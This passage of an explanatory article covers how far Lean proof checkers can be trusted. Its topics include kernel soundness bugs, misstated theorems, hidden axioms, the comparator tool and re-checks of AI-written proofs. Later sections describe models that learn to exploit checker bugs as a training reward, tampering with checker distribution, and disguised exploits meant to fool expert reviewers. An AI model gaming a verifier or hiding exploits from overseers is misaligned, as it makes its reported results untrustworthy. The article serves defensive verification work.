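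For someone deciding whether to run a second checker, the results for pairs of programs matter more than those for the whole group. The failure counts in the paper imply that a single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, on average, and a randomly chosen pair failed together on about 13. If failures had been independent, the pair would have failed together on fewer than one. The independence assumption therefore underestimated joint failures by a factor of more than 30, but a second program would still have exposed about 98 percent of the first one's failures.

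Supporters of the method, mainly Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and former students of his, objected that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than the programs in those UCLA experiments that reported failure rates. A later NASA-led study of 20 programs also found that failures were not independent. Knight and Leveson also noted in their reply, in a point that bears on the Collatz case, that many of the faults that made programs fail together looked unrelated, and some were in entirely different parts of the programs.

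The two sides also disagreed about whether programs that fail on the same input with different wrong outputs should count as failing together. This question doesn't arise for proof checkers, because a checker either accepts a proof or doesn't, so two checkers that wrongly accept the same file give the same wrong output.

### The same experiment with AI programmers

It now takes little effort to have an AI agent write another checker in a different language. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment to test whether agent-written programs fail independently. They gave the original specification to five agent systems running 23 models and asked for versions in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance test.

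At least two programs failed on the same input 429 times in a million, compared with an expected 115. The most common mistake was again geometric. Part of the task is to find the smallest circle that contains three points, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. Writing the programs in different languages did little to prevent shared failures. Ron and colleagues found 146 pairs of programs in different languages in which both programs failed at least once. In 81 of these pairs, both failed on exactly the same inputs.

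A majority vote among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of that reduction came from outvoting one program that failed more than 10,000 times. Voting did little against the circle mistake because so many programs had it.

The task is small compared with a Lean kernel, and the models in the experiment are several generations old. But the finding about languages probably applies to Lean checkers too, because an author can misread the rule for recursors as easily when writing in Fortran as in Rust.

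### A search needs only one shared failure

All these figures come from random inputs. They are a fair guide for honest proofs, where a mistake gets through only if it happens to hit a gap in the checker, but a poor one for proofs written by someone looking for such a gap.

Knight and Leveson's data contain 162 pairs made up of one program from each university. A million random tests produced no shared failures in 126 of the pairs and exactly one in each of another nine. One shared failure in a million tests is an excellent result for everyday use, but the pair offers no protection against an attacker who finds that input and submits it every time. The 126 pairs with no shared failures may also be unsafe, because random tests cover only a tiny part of the inputs an attacker could construct.

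Testing can't establish that checkers fail independently, even if their errors are random. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence when the required failure rate is extremely low, because observing the failures would take too many tests. If someone deliberately searches for a file that every checker wrongly accepts, the risk depends on whether such a file exists and how much work it takes to find, rather than on a failure rate.

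Lean's checkers are public, so an attacker can run them all privately and submit a file only after it has passed. An AI system that gets a reward whenever the checkers accept is doing much the same thing, even if nobody intended an attack. Adding another checker makes it harder to find a false proof that passes, but how much harder depends on the bugs. An attacker who has found a gap like the phantom parameter in one kernel then has to find any suitable error in the others.

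### Paulson's objection

Lawrence Paulson, one of the creators of the proof assistant Isabelle, responded to the Collatz case in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on his blog, Machine Logic. He complains that Lean's kernel does too much, though he mentions that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too.

Paulson observes that only systems that keep proofs as terms seem to need so much in the kernel. Systems with the LCF architecture, such as Isabelle, start from a few primitive rules, and code outside the kernel does the laborious work of constructing inductive types and recursive functions from them. If that code has a bug, the kernel rejects one of the steps and the user gets an error message instead of a false theorem. A commenter in the Hacker News discussion of Paulson's post pointed out that the kernel of HOL Light, another LCF system, is about 500 lines long, in a single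 file. Lean's kernel takes up a directory of C++ files.

The Collatz bug is a good example in support of Paulson's argument, because the faulty code translated one kind of type into another, work that an LCF system leaves outside the kernel. The size of Lean's kernel also weakens the case for second checkers, because anyone who writes one has to reproduce the whole kernel, including the parts where mistakes are most likely.

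Replies on Hacker News were mixed. One commenter wrote that a system that stores its proofs has to keep them from becoming enormous. Lean's kernel therefore evaluates functions itself, whereas a HOL Light user has to build a calculation from individual kernel steps. This is an advantage of putting computation in the kernel, but it doesn't obviously justify nested types. Another commenter wrote that every proof assistant has to do this logic somewhere, whether or not that part is called the kernel. That is true, but whether a bug in the code can produce a false theorem depends on where the code is.

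The Lean FRO responded in July by promising more hardening, more testing and more independent checkers. More checkers help most if their authors approach the difficult parts differently. Users also have to keep the checkers up to date, and one Hacker News commenter warned that this creates a new danger, because it may be easier for an AI model trying to get a proof accepted to tamper with how a checker is distributed than to find a soundness bug in it.

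Verifying a kernel would catch missing checks more thoroughly, because no one can prove it correct while it lacks a necessary check. But Carneiro's proofs about Lean4Lean don't yet cover inductive types.

The July fix made the kernel type-check phantom arguments, but a well-typed argument can still break another rule. In the definition of a type with parameters, every mention of the new type must use those same parameters. The kernel could miss a mention with different parameters in a phantom argument because it dropped the argument before applying this rule. Since version 4.34.0, the kernel has rejected such declarations. The developers list this change as hardening, not as a fix for a known soundness bug.

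### Translating inductive types into simpler ones

It may also be possible to take some of these types out of the kernel, as Paulson wants. Breitner proposed this for nested types in 2024. For a tree that contains a list of trees, Lean would first define the tree together with its own special type of lists, as the kernel already does internally. It would then have the kernel treat the special type as another name for the ordinary `List Tree`, and the kernel would only have to check that the two match.

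For the example with the phantom parameter, this step would include an ordinary definition:

```
def LabelledT := Labelled T 5
```

The kernel type-checks every definition, so a proposition in place of the 5 would cause an error. Nobody would have to remember to write a special check for phantom arguments.

The same approach can remove mutual types. Carneiro showed in Breitner's thread how to merge a tree and its list into one type, with a label that distinguishes them. Without the parameter for the type of data, his encoding looks like this:

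```
inductive Kind where
  | tree
  | list

inductive TreeGen : Kind → Type where
  | node : TreeGen .list → TreeGen .tree
  | nil  : TreeGen .list
  | cons : TreeGen .tree → TreeGen .list → TreeGen .list

def Tree := TreeGen .tree
```

A kernel that supported only single types could check this. In the theory of Lean 3, all inductive types can even be reduced to one very general type of trees and a few other fixed types.

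Carneiro said he would love to see the handling of nested types moved out of the kernel, but he was wary of Breitner's method. Making a kernel treat two types as the same after the fact adds new definitional equalities, and the wrong ones could make reduction run forever. He was also concerned about speed, which was why Lean 4 moved the translation into the kernel. Lean 3 did the translation outside the kernel, and Carneiro remembers that version as buggy and incomplete. Those bugs were a nuisance to users, but they could not make the kernel accept a false theorem.

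A separate checker can use a translation without changing Lean, so the translation's speed and extra equalities don't affect people writing proofs. The new checker lean-inductive-models translates inductive types into simpler ones. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), it caught both exploits that OpenAI's agent had built from the cache flaw. A translation should be good at exposing a broken recursor, because it must build the recursor from simpler types instead of relying on the kernel's version. But Nanoda also caught both exploits, so these results don't show whether the translation can detect errors that a separately written kernel misses.

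## What no re-check can detect: wrong statements, definitions and axioms

More and better kernels make it harder to get an invalid proof accepted, but they don't help against a valid proof of the wrong theorem. In *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (1997), Pollack imagined receiving computer files from someone who claims they prove Fermat's Last Theorem. A program can decide whether the files contain a correct proof, but it can't decide whether the theorem they prove is Fermat's, because the files don't contain what mathematicians mean by Fermat's Last Theorem for the program to compare with the formula.

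A correct checker must accept any term that has the stated type, so all the programs in the Lean Kernel Arena could accept a proof of a theorem that nobody meant to state.

### Three valid proofs

This theorem has a hypothesis that can never hold:

```
theorem strange (n : Nat) (h : n < 0) : n = n + 1 :=
  absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero n)
```

The theorem states that n equals n + 1 for every natural number n below 0. This is true because there are no such numbers. The proof combines the hypothesis h, that n is below 0, with a library theorem that no natural number is below 0. These contradict each other, so the same proof would work for any other conclusion.

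Few people would overlook `n < 0`, but an impossible condition can also be hidden in a definition. Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Conjectures*, describe a public collection of mathematical problems stated in Lean. One definition in it was meant to pick out the polynomials whose coefficients are all odd:

```
before:  ∀ i, Odd (f.coeff i)
after:   ∀ i ≤ f.natDegree, Odd (f.coeff i)
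```

In Mathlib, a polynomial has a coefficient for every i, and those above its degree are 0. For example, the coefficients of x + 1 are 1, 1, 0, 0 and so on. Since 0 is even, no polynomial met the original condition, so any theorem about all polynomials that meet it would have been vacuously true, like `strange`.

A second source of wrong statements is a convention that the reader doesn't expect. On natural numbers, Lean defines 2 - 3 as 0 and 1 / 0 as 0, because a function in Lean must return a value for every input of the right type. These choices don't cause contradictions, but they can make a statement trivial. Suppose a bank wants a proof that no withdrawal can overdraw an account:

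```
theorem never_overdrawn (balance withdrawal : Nat) :
    balance - withdrawal ≥ 0 := Nat.zero_le _
```

The theorem holds even for a balance of 2 and a withdrawal of 3. A useful version would use integers, or prove that the withdrawal is at most the balance. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) audited five collections of Lean problems and found that subtraction on natural numbers had changed the meaning of several problems in two of them.

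The third example gives a familiar symbol a new meaning. Rute posted a version of it in May 2025:

```
local instance instNatAdd : Add Nat := ⟨Nat.mul⟩
theorem foo : 1 + 0 = 0 := rfl
```

The first line makes Lean interpret the plus sign between natural numbers as multiplication, so the theorem means 1 · 0 = 0, which is true. It passes the build and lean4checker, and `#print axioms` shows nothing unusual, but Lean displays the theorem as `1 + 0 = 0`.

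### Mistakes that experts make

Most wrong statements are honest mistakes. By its own count, the *Formal Conjectures* project had fixed 291 of them in a collection of 7,559 statements. In 48 percent of the 291 cases, the person translating the problem had misrepresented it, for example by leaving out a hypothesis. Another 35 percent came from misunderstanding Lean's types or operations. Only 16 cases came from an error in the source. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) counts 511 merged fixes in the same project, presumably by a broader definition.

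A misplaced parenthesis can make a formal statement wrong. One problem is to determine whether a ratio f(n)/n has an infinite upper limit, meaning that it takes arbitrarily large values as n grows. In the Lean version, "= ∞" was inside the parentheses instead of outside, so the question became whether the ratio itself is infinite for infinitely many n, which is impossible because each f(n) is a finite number. Lean accepted the file because Mathlib also defines upper limits for sequences of propositions.

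Another mistake came to light because it made the problem too easy. Erdős and Hajnal had asked about a huge graph in which every subgraph of a certain infinite size needs at most a countable infinity of colours to give neighbouring points different colours. A later version left out "at most", so every such subgraph had to need exactly that many. No graph can meet this condition, because a subgraph with all its edges deleted needs only one colour. Commenters on a website for Erdős's problems found a trivial solution to this version, and Google DeepMind's prover AlphaProof found one for the variant in which subgraphs must keep all the edges between their points.

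Careful human review can miss mistakes in formal statements. Browning and colleagues, including Kevin Buzzard, spent ten months writing Lean statements by hand for the main results of 50 papers in a leading journal. They reviewed each statement in depth and then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol audit them. The audits found mistakes in the Lean statements for 11 of the 50 papers. For another seven, the paper itself omitted an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. For example, one paper bounds a positive quantity by a multiple of log ℓ but doesn't exclude ℓ = 1, where the logarithm is 0.

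The group corrected the statements before publishing them, and by early October 2026 provers had submitted accepted proofs for 40 of the 50. Barring a kernel bug, a proof shows that a statement isn't false, which rules out mistakes like the log ℓ one, but the statement could still be weaker than the one in the paper.

When an AI system attempts a list of open problems, the ones it solves are especially likely to be misstated. Suppose a list has 1,000 problems, and mistakes have made 20 of them easy. If a prover solves 18 of these and 10 of the 980 correctly stated ones, almost two thirds of its successes are on misstated problems, which make up only 2 percent of the list. Firsching and colleagues report that when they inspect AlphaProof's proofs and disproofs, they find mainly misstated problems. The project therefore has people inspect any solution to an open conjecture, even after the kernel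 has accepted it.

### What an axiom list shows

Even if the statement and its definitions are right, the proof may depend on an unproved assumption. A checker can find every axiom that a proof uses, but it has no way to tell whether an axiom is true. These are Lean's three standard axioms, without some of their arguments:

```
propext           (a ↔ b) → a = b
Quot.sound        r a b → Quot.mk r a = Quot.mk r b
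Classical.choice  Nonempty α → α
```

The axiom `propext` lets equivalent propositions replace each other anywhere. `Quot.sound` makes related elements equal in a quotient. For example, if hours are related when they differ by a multiple of 12, then 1 and 13 become the same hour. `Classical.choice` takes a proof that a type has at least one element and returns an element, without any rule for computing which one. Lean's library uses it to prove the law of the excluded middle, that every proposition is either true or false. Lean's developers regard all three axioms as benign.

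A finished proof should never depend on `sorryAx`, the axiom behind `sorry`.

Axioms that rely on compiled code are harder to judge. `native_decide` used to have the kernel call compiled code when checking a proof, and each such proof relied on the general axioms `Lean.ofReduceBool` and `Lean.trustCompiler`. Since Lean 4.29.0, the tactic has run the code itself and added a separate axiom for each result, as Breitner (2026) explains in *Heads up*. Lean 4.35.0 removed the old mechanism. An external checker can now read each result as an ordinary axiom.

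Trusting such a result means trusting more than the compiler, because library authors can tell Lean to run different code, including C code, in place of a function's definition. Carneiro (2025), in *ofReduceBool and all that*, objected that the old axioms covered an unbounded set of such replacements, so the axioms were useful only for confirming that a proof did not depend on them. The new axioms identify the computation but not the replacement code that ran during it.

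The list of axioms that `#print axioms` reports has also been wrong. In *soundness bug*, Carneiro (2023) made compiled code depend on a random byte, so that it could return `false` when the kernel checked one theorem and `true` when it checked the next. Together the theorems proved `False`, but `#print axioms` reported no axioms. Lean's developers later added a reference to `trustCompiler` to the function that ran compiled code, so that the command would report it.

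### From a silent assumption to a rejection

Suppose a proof of several thousand lines contains this one:

```
axiom Nat.gap_bound : ∀ n : Nat, ∃ p, p > n ∧ Prime p ∧ Prime (p + 2)
```

This is the twin prime conjecture, under a name that makes it look like a routine lemma. The final theorem could follow from it in a few steps. Different checks give these results:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Building the project | succeeds |
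| Replay with leanchecker | no error |
| `#print axioms` | lists `Nat.gap_bound` with the standard axioms |
| A checker that permits only the three standard axioms | rejects the proof |

`#print axioms` helps only if someone reads its output. A list of permitted axioms, which both nanoda and comparator support, makes the check automatic. The list should specify each axiom's statement as well as its name, because whoever supplies an export file could declare any proposition as an axiom named `propext`.

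Whether an axiom on the list is safe can also depend on the checker. Hanson (2026), in *Why does the daily Nanoda check allow Lean.trustCompiler?*, asked about the fourth axiom permitted in Mathlib's daily check. `trustCompiler` asserts only the proposition `True`, and nanoda never runs compiled code, so permitting the axiom there is harmless. But the official kernel in January 2026 did run compiled code, and Robin Arnez showed in the same thread that Lean could derive `ofReduceBool` from `trustCompiler` alone. A checker that used that kernel with the same list would therefore have accepted results computed by compiled code.

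A theorem with a clean axiom list can also be conditional. The author could delete `Nat.gap_bound` and make the twin prime conjecture a hypothesis of the final theorem instead. This is a legitimate way to state a conditional result, but no axiom checker will flag the assumption, so a reader has to notice it in the theorem's statement.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in the margin

In September 2026, after Anthropic had announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean, the security company Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*. It presents a Lean proof short enough to fit in a screenshot. The theorem is stated correctly and Lean 4.33.1 shows blue check marks beside it, but the proof is nonsense, even though it doesn't exploit a kernel bug.

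It uses `String.Pos.Raw.extract`, a function that cuts a piece out of a string. For one byte at an enormously high position, the function's definition in Lean's logic gives the empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole original string. Ordinary evaluation therefore proved that the piece was empty, while `native_decide` introduced the claim that it contained text. These results contradict each other, so any statement can be proved from them, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

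`#print axioms` lists four axioms for the proof:

```
propext
Classical.choice
Quot.sound
flt._native.native_decide.ax_1_1
```

The fourth axiom records the wrong result from the compiled code. As with `Nat.gap_bound`, a replay with leanchecker would find no error, but a check that permits only the three standard axioms would reject the proof. Trail of Bits recommends more work on alternative kernels, which is sensible in general but would not help here without a list of permitted axioms, because any correct kernel that accepts the fourth axiom will accept the proof.

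The company found the mismatch while using GPT-5.6 to review code. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0-rc2 (2026-08-21)* (2026) describes the memory error as a use after free, meaning the compiled code used memory it had already released. Lean's developers merged a fix for this error within about three hours, but making the compiled function agree with its definition took five days. More such mismatches are likely, since `native_decide` was already well known for soundness bugs, as Eric Wieser remarked in December 2025. Mathlib doesn't allow the tactic.

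### When the display is misleading

People read a theorem as text, but a checker works on an internal expression. Pollack pointed out that a checker's verdict is useless to someone who doesn't know how the two correspond. *Pollack-inconsistency* (Wiedijk, 2012) named the problem after him. A system is Pollack-consistent if it can read back every formula it prints and get the same formula.

Lean fails this test on Rute's example. It prints the theorem as `1 + 0 = 0`, but in a new file, the same text refers to ordinary addition and is false. The export file does record the difference. With most of the implicit details written out, the left-hand side looks like this:

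```
ordinary addition:  HAdd.hAdd Nat Nat Nat (instHAdd Nat instAddNat) 1 0
Rute's example:     HAdd.hAdd Nat Nat Nat (instHAdd Nat instNatAdd) 1 0
```

A checker that prints terms in this raw form ignores any notation defined in the source file. But a reader still has to notice that `instNatAdd` isn't Lean's own `instAddNat` and look up its definition. Two different names can also look identical. *Adversarial inputs*, a chapter of Bailey's book, warns of lookalike characters, such as a Cyrillic о in place of the Latin o in `odd`. A file could define both names and use the wrong one in the theorem.

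Making Lean Pollack-consistent would be difficult because users can define their own notation. According to the book's chapter *Future work and open issues*, a checker could display theorems in familiar notation only if its printer supported Lean's extension system, which would add a lot of code that users have to trust. Metamath Zero uses a trusted parser instead, but Lean files can change Lean's parser as they run. *HOL Zero’s Solutions for Pollack-Inconsistency* (Adams, 2016) describes a proof assistant designed to avoid the problem, but to do the same in Lean, users would have to give up some of the notation that makes large projects readable.

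### What people still have to read

According to Pollack, a reader needs to examine only the axioms, the statement and every definition that the statement uses, directly or through other definitions. For `three_is_odd`, those definitions are `odd` and the library's definitions of "exists", equality, addition and multiplication. The reader can skip lemmas and definitions that appear only in the proof, because the checker has confirmed that the proof uses them correctly. Even if a proof has millions of lines, the reader may therefore need to read only a page closely, provided the statement relies mostly on well-tested Mathlib definitions.

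The reader also has to find out what each symbol refers to and which type of number each variable has. Imported files can change notation or the meaning of an operation, so the reader has to check them too. It helps to try values where conventions often cause trouble, such as 0, 1 and the empty set, and to compare the order of "for all" and "there exists" with the original statement.

Some of this work can be done by proving small theorems. One can test a definition of `odd` by proving that 3 is odd and 4 is not, and test a theorem's hypotheses by proving that some object satisfies all of them. Nobody could do this for `n < 0`, and an attempt with x + 1 would have exposed the faulty definition of odd coefficients. Tests and basic facts about definitions make up 36 percent of the statements in *Formal Conjectures*. Such tests catch only the mistakes someone thinks to test for, so the AI audits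 of the journal theorems are a useful addition to human review.

If a problem asks for an answer, someone has to read the answer as well. Suppose it asks for the smallest number with a certain property. A solver could define the answer as "the smallest number with that property" and prove that it is correct. The proof would be valid, but readers still would not know what the number is.

Comparator saves people from rereading the statement in every submission, but it can't check whether the trusted statement is right. If that statement contains `n < 0` by mistake, comparator will accept a proof like the one for `strange`.

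## Re-checking large proofs written by AI systems

Comparator, Lean's official tool for judging proofs from untrusted authors, combines most of the checks described so far in one run. The Lean FRO developed it for AIMO, a series of competitions in which AI models solve mathematical problems. Lean's guide to validating proofs calls comparator with external checkers the "gold standard" for high-risk situations. An older version of the guide listed proof marketplaces and competitions with large rewards as examples of these situations, and the current version adds unaligned AI.

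### How comparator reaches a verdict

The user first writes a trusted file, the challenge, which contains the theorem's statement and definitions, with `sorry` in place of the proof:

```
def odd (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k + 1
theorem three_is_odd : odd 3 := sorry
```

Whoever claims to have a proof supplies the solution, a file in which the same theorem has a real proof. A configuration file names both files, the theorems to compare and the axioms that the solution may use:

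```
{
  "challenge_module": "Challenge",
  "solution_module": "Solution",
  "theorem_names": ["three_is_odd"],
  "permitted_axioms": ["propext", "Quot.sound", "Classical.choice"],
  "enable_nanoda": true
}
```

These are the steps, based on Lean's README for comparator:

| Step | What it rules out | What the user still trusts |
|---|---|---|
| The user writes the challenge | a statement chosen to suit the proof | the statement and everything it imports |
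| Comparator builds and exports the challenge, then the solution, in a sandbox | damage to Lean, the challenge or the checkers | the sandbox, the operating system and the hardware |
| It compares every declaration that the statement uses | a changed statement or definition | comparator's own code and the exporter |
| It compares the solution's axioms with the list | `sorry` and extra axioms | the permitted axioms |
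| It replays the solution through the official kernel | invalid proofs, and theorems that never reached the kernel | Lean's logic and the official kernel |
| Optionally, nanoda checks the solution too | proofs that exploit a bug in only one of the kernels | Lean's logic, and that one of the two kernels is correct |

During the build, the solution's metaprograms can read the whole file system but write only to the project's build directory and the directory for system devices, so they can't replace Lean or a checker with a program that approves everything. Comparator exports the challenge before it builds the solution, so the solution can't alter the trusted copy. These protections fail if the user has already compiled the solution outside the sandbox, for example to test it.

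A vulnerability affects landrun, the sandbox program, on Linux versions before 7.1, so the command in the README blocks one kind of communication between programs. A user who doesn't want to rely on landrun for the build can build the project on another machine and copy over the compiled files, which comparator will not rebuild.

The comparison covers the definitions the theorem uses as well as its text, so comparator rejects a solution that defines `odd` as n = 2k. It also always includes the core library declarations that have a built-in meaning in the kernel. This blocks an attack in which an export file defines `Nat.add` as multiplication and then exploits the kernel's built-in addition.

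The replay runs inside comparator's own process. The developers argue that this is safe because the worst a malicious proof can do at that point is make the kernel accept it, which it could also do in a separate process. That seems right for the official kernel's result, but a memory error during the replay could in principle also affect the code that reports nanoda's result. Running the replay in a separate process would prevent that.

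With nanoda enabled, one correct kernel is enough. July's false disproof of the Collatz conjecture got past both because neither was correct.

A challenge can also leave a definition open for the solution to fill in, for example to ask whether a conjecture is true or false:

```
def Answer : Prop := sorry
theorem challenge : RiemannHypothesis ↔ Answer := sorry
```

A problem might ask a solver to define `Answer`, which is intended to be `True` or `False`, and prove that it is equivalent to `RiemannHypothesis`. But a solver could define `Answer` as `RiemannHypothesis` itself and prove the equivalence in one step. Comparator would accept this, so its developers require a further check of every such definition, possibly by a person.

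### The Riemann hypothesis

The proof that Levent Alpöge released on 20 November 2026 has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, found much of the argument, and that Alpöge admitted publishing it before he had mastered the mathematics around it. No one could vouch for the proof from their own understanding of it.

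Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any proof "checked in Lean". Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* summarizes them as whether the statement is right, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities answered all four in a joint statement and expressed "full confidence" in the proof. The Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the statement. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reproduces it in full in *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026).

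Alpöge and Claude did not write the statement. It was already part of Mathlib, and Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described it more than a year before the proof. According to the joint statement, experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it carefully, but the text doesn't name them. Someone then wrote a file that imports only Mathlib and isolates the statement. Such a challenge needs just two lines:

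```
import Mathlib
theorem rh : RiemannHypothesis := sorry
```

Comparator and the compare mode of a checker called con-leche both confirmed that the library proves this theorem. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT who kept a public log of the checks, also tested whether the proof could be used to derive other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. This tests the definitions, because a mistake in them could make such a derivation fail.

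Dozens of people compiled the library and got the same export file. Sutherland's isolated rebuild matched it byte for byte, according to Xataka. Everyone who checked the export was therefore checking the same proof. A problem with one person's machine or copy of Lean would have produced a different file.

News reports of Sutherland's log give these results as of 22 November:

| Checker | What it checked | Result |
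|---|---|---|
| con-leche | full export | accepted in 3 min 15 s |
| nanoda | full export | accepted in 27 min 42 s, on 80 threads |
| Lean4Lean | each module separately | accepted all 175,187 |
| Official kernel | each module separately | accepted all 175,187 |
| Official kernel | full export | still running |

unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) adds that the five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Besides the Riemann hypothesis itself, the library proves the generalized version for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to the zeta function.

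The last row of the table comes from *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a report on the Russian site ixbt.com. It seems to conflict with the joint statement, which a day earlier had listed the official kernel among the programs that checked the export. The statement doesn't include run times or identify who ran each program, so someone else may have finished before Sutherland. A slow run would not be surprising, because nanoda used up to 37 hours of processor time and the official kernel needs about twice as much as nanoda for Mathlib. At that ratio, replaying the whole export in a single thread could take three days.

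The unfinished run mattered less because the official kernel had already accepted every module separately, and two other checkers had accepted the full export. Finishing it could have shown whether the official kernel also accepted the proof when reading it from a text file instead of .olean files, which untrusted code might have tampered with.

Five modules failed in Lean4Lean at first because they reached its limit on computation steps. They passed after Sutherland raised the limit. Someone who saw only the first result might have taken it as evidence of a flaw in the proof.

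Two of the checkers that accepted the proof, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false theorem, provided that set theory is consistent. Carneiro has been working towards such a result for Lean4Lean. The formal proof for con-leche and con-ron is probably the strongest evidence in the joint statement, because it also covers errors in Lean's logic. A program still had to check the proof about con-leche, and a compiler had to translate con-leche into machine code. The ordinary checkers offer some protection against mistakes in either step.

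### Fermat's Last Theorem

Anthropic had completed its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem three months earlier. Dozens of Claude agents worked on a platform that compiled the proof of each theorem separately, against only the statements of the theorems it used, and these separate proofs had passed before anyone checked the whole. Compiling proofs separately lets agents work in parallel, but it can miss errors in how the proofs depend on one another. For example, if theorem A relies on B and B relies on A, each proof passes on its own although neither theorem has been proved.

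Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes how the team re-checked a proof written by AI agents. When the platform marked the final theorem as proved on 17 August, one agent reported it as proved only "pending the independent re-check". The next morning the team recompiled all 29,511 theorems from source outside the platform. A day later they built everything as a single Lean project, where a theorem can use only what comes before it. They set the build to fail if the final theorem used `sorry` or any axiom other than the standard three. The build also derived Mathlib's statement of Fermat's Last Theorem from the version the agents had proved.

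The team then ran comparator against a reference file that imports only Mathlib, and comparator replayed the entire proof through the official kernel. Nanoda, with small patches to make it faster, also accepted every declaration. According to Anthropic, these patches don't change nanoda's typing rules. They are public and worth inspecting, since one of the official kernel's soundness bugs was in a cache that existed only for speed.

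Anthropic ran these checks on its own proof. Buzzard, who leads a separate project to formalize the theorem, also compiled the code and checked it himself, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

Building a proof of this size takes far more computation than checking its export. A clean build of the Fermat project takes 5 hours and 52 minutes on 96 processor cores with 512 GiB of memory, or about 560 core-hours. Checking the export of the longer Riemann proof with nanoda took at most 37 core-hours.

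Upgrading such a project to a newer version of Lean also takes a lot of work. Moving one from Lean 4.30 to 4.33 changed 26 percent of the proof files, and 19 percent needed individual repairs. Checking the old export with a newer kernel avoids this work.

### When the verdict is a training reward

Checking is harder when developers use the same tools to train a model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many attempted proofs, a checker marks each one, and training makes the accepted ones more likely. If the model can't yet prove a theorem, all its honest attempts fail. If the checker then accepts a single invalid proof, training reinforces only that proof.

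In Rute's 2025 thread about a better Lean checker, GasStationManager, who wrote SafeVerify, said that the proof checker defines the reward and that a model that explores enough is likely to find any flaw in the checker. Rute added that a model can find a bug by chance while trying millions of things, then learn to use it again, without any devious plan.

Bailey doubted that one checker could suit every purpose. He thought replaying everything was appropriate for a high-profile result but too slow for a training loop, and that AI developers would put their own needs ahead of adopting a standard tool. Axiom Math's fast check, for example, compromises on thoroughness by skipping the replay.

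Bailey also wondered whether accepting some false proofs made DeepSeek's model worse or only inflated its reported results. GasStationManager replied that the model had probably learned to repeat the trick in similar situations, whereas correct feedback could have taught it a real proof. If so, repairing the checker would not undo what the model had learned. The developers of LongCat-Flash-Prover evidently thought the damage was real, since they not only fixed their test but also went back to an earlier version of the model.

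A training run also needs rules for cases that a person would otherwise look into:

- **Versions.** An old checker gives the model every bug that developers have fixed since. Reservoir describes a benchmark by Lean's developers that pins comparator, lean4export and landrun to exact revisions, partly because landrun's version number is unreliable and its tagged releases up to 0.1.15 lack fixes that comparator needs. Axiom Math's documentation describes a comparator service that supports only Lean 4.21.0, which is older than all the kernel fixes of summer 2026. The service ignores a request for any other version, so a valid proof may fail because Lean's syntax has changed.
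- **Timeouts.** The sample request in the same documentation sets a limit of 120 seconds, not far above comparator's median of about 96. Counting a timeout as a failure costs some valid proofs. Counting it as a success would reward proofs for being slow to check.
- **Disagreements.** With nanoda enabled, comparator passes a proof only if both kernels accept it. This is the safer rule for training, because a wrongly rejected proof only goes unrewarded, whereas a wrongly accepted one teaches the model a trick. But a disagreement may also be the first sign of a kernel bug, and a bare pass or fail hides it.

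Rewarding AI systems for programs that come with proofs adds another risk, because Lean can run replacement code instead of a function's definition, and a proof about the definition may not hold for the replacement. According to Reservoir, SafeVerify doesn't check for such replacements, and its developer suggests searching the source code for them. In Rute's thread, he worried that a model might one day prove its code does one thing when the code does another, and that nobody would notice until people were using it.

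### A bet on the experts

In 2026 two specialists bet $256 on whether experts would recognize a flawed proof in time. One is a formal-methods researcher who has also worked in applied security. The other writes and reviews metaprograms at the Mathlib Initiative. The researcher wins if, within a year, someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that meets these conditions:

- It passes comparator.
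- At least two experienced Lean programmers examine it and discuss it on Lean's forum.
- It is flawed, either because its statement is subtly wrong or because it exploits a bug in Lean.
- The experts need at least 48 hours to discover this.

Both expect AI systems to find and exploit more soundness bugs, but they disagree mainly about how well people can detect the result. The researcher argues that AI companies have strong reasons to train models on Lean proofs, and that such training keeps producing models that cheat. Training that rewards a model for getting past both the kernel and the company's monitoring could also produce a model that is good at fooling people. Experience in security has made the researcher wary of assuming that any system is safe. Some attacks use physical effects in memory chips that software designers never considered.

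The metaprogrammer thinks it would be hard to write an exploit that looks normal under every kind of inspection. For example, Lean's elaborator rejects the ill-typed declaration in the Collatz proof if someone writes it out as source code, and the editor reports an error when it tries to display the declaration. Experts could run such tests automatically on every declaration in an export file, without running any of the attacker's code. Code that interferes with Lean's normal processing also has to call certain distinctive functions, which a text search can often find.

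The metaprogrammer worries mainly about the size of proofs, because people can audit a short proof well, but an AI system can hide a small exploit in 100 million lines.

The false Collatz disproof is a partial precedent. Three days passed between its publication and the bug report, but the researcher says everyone who reviewed the proof could tell it was cheating. Its author also published it to make a point, so it doesn't show how well a model could disguise an exploit.

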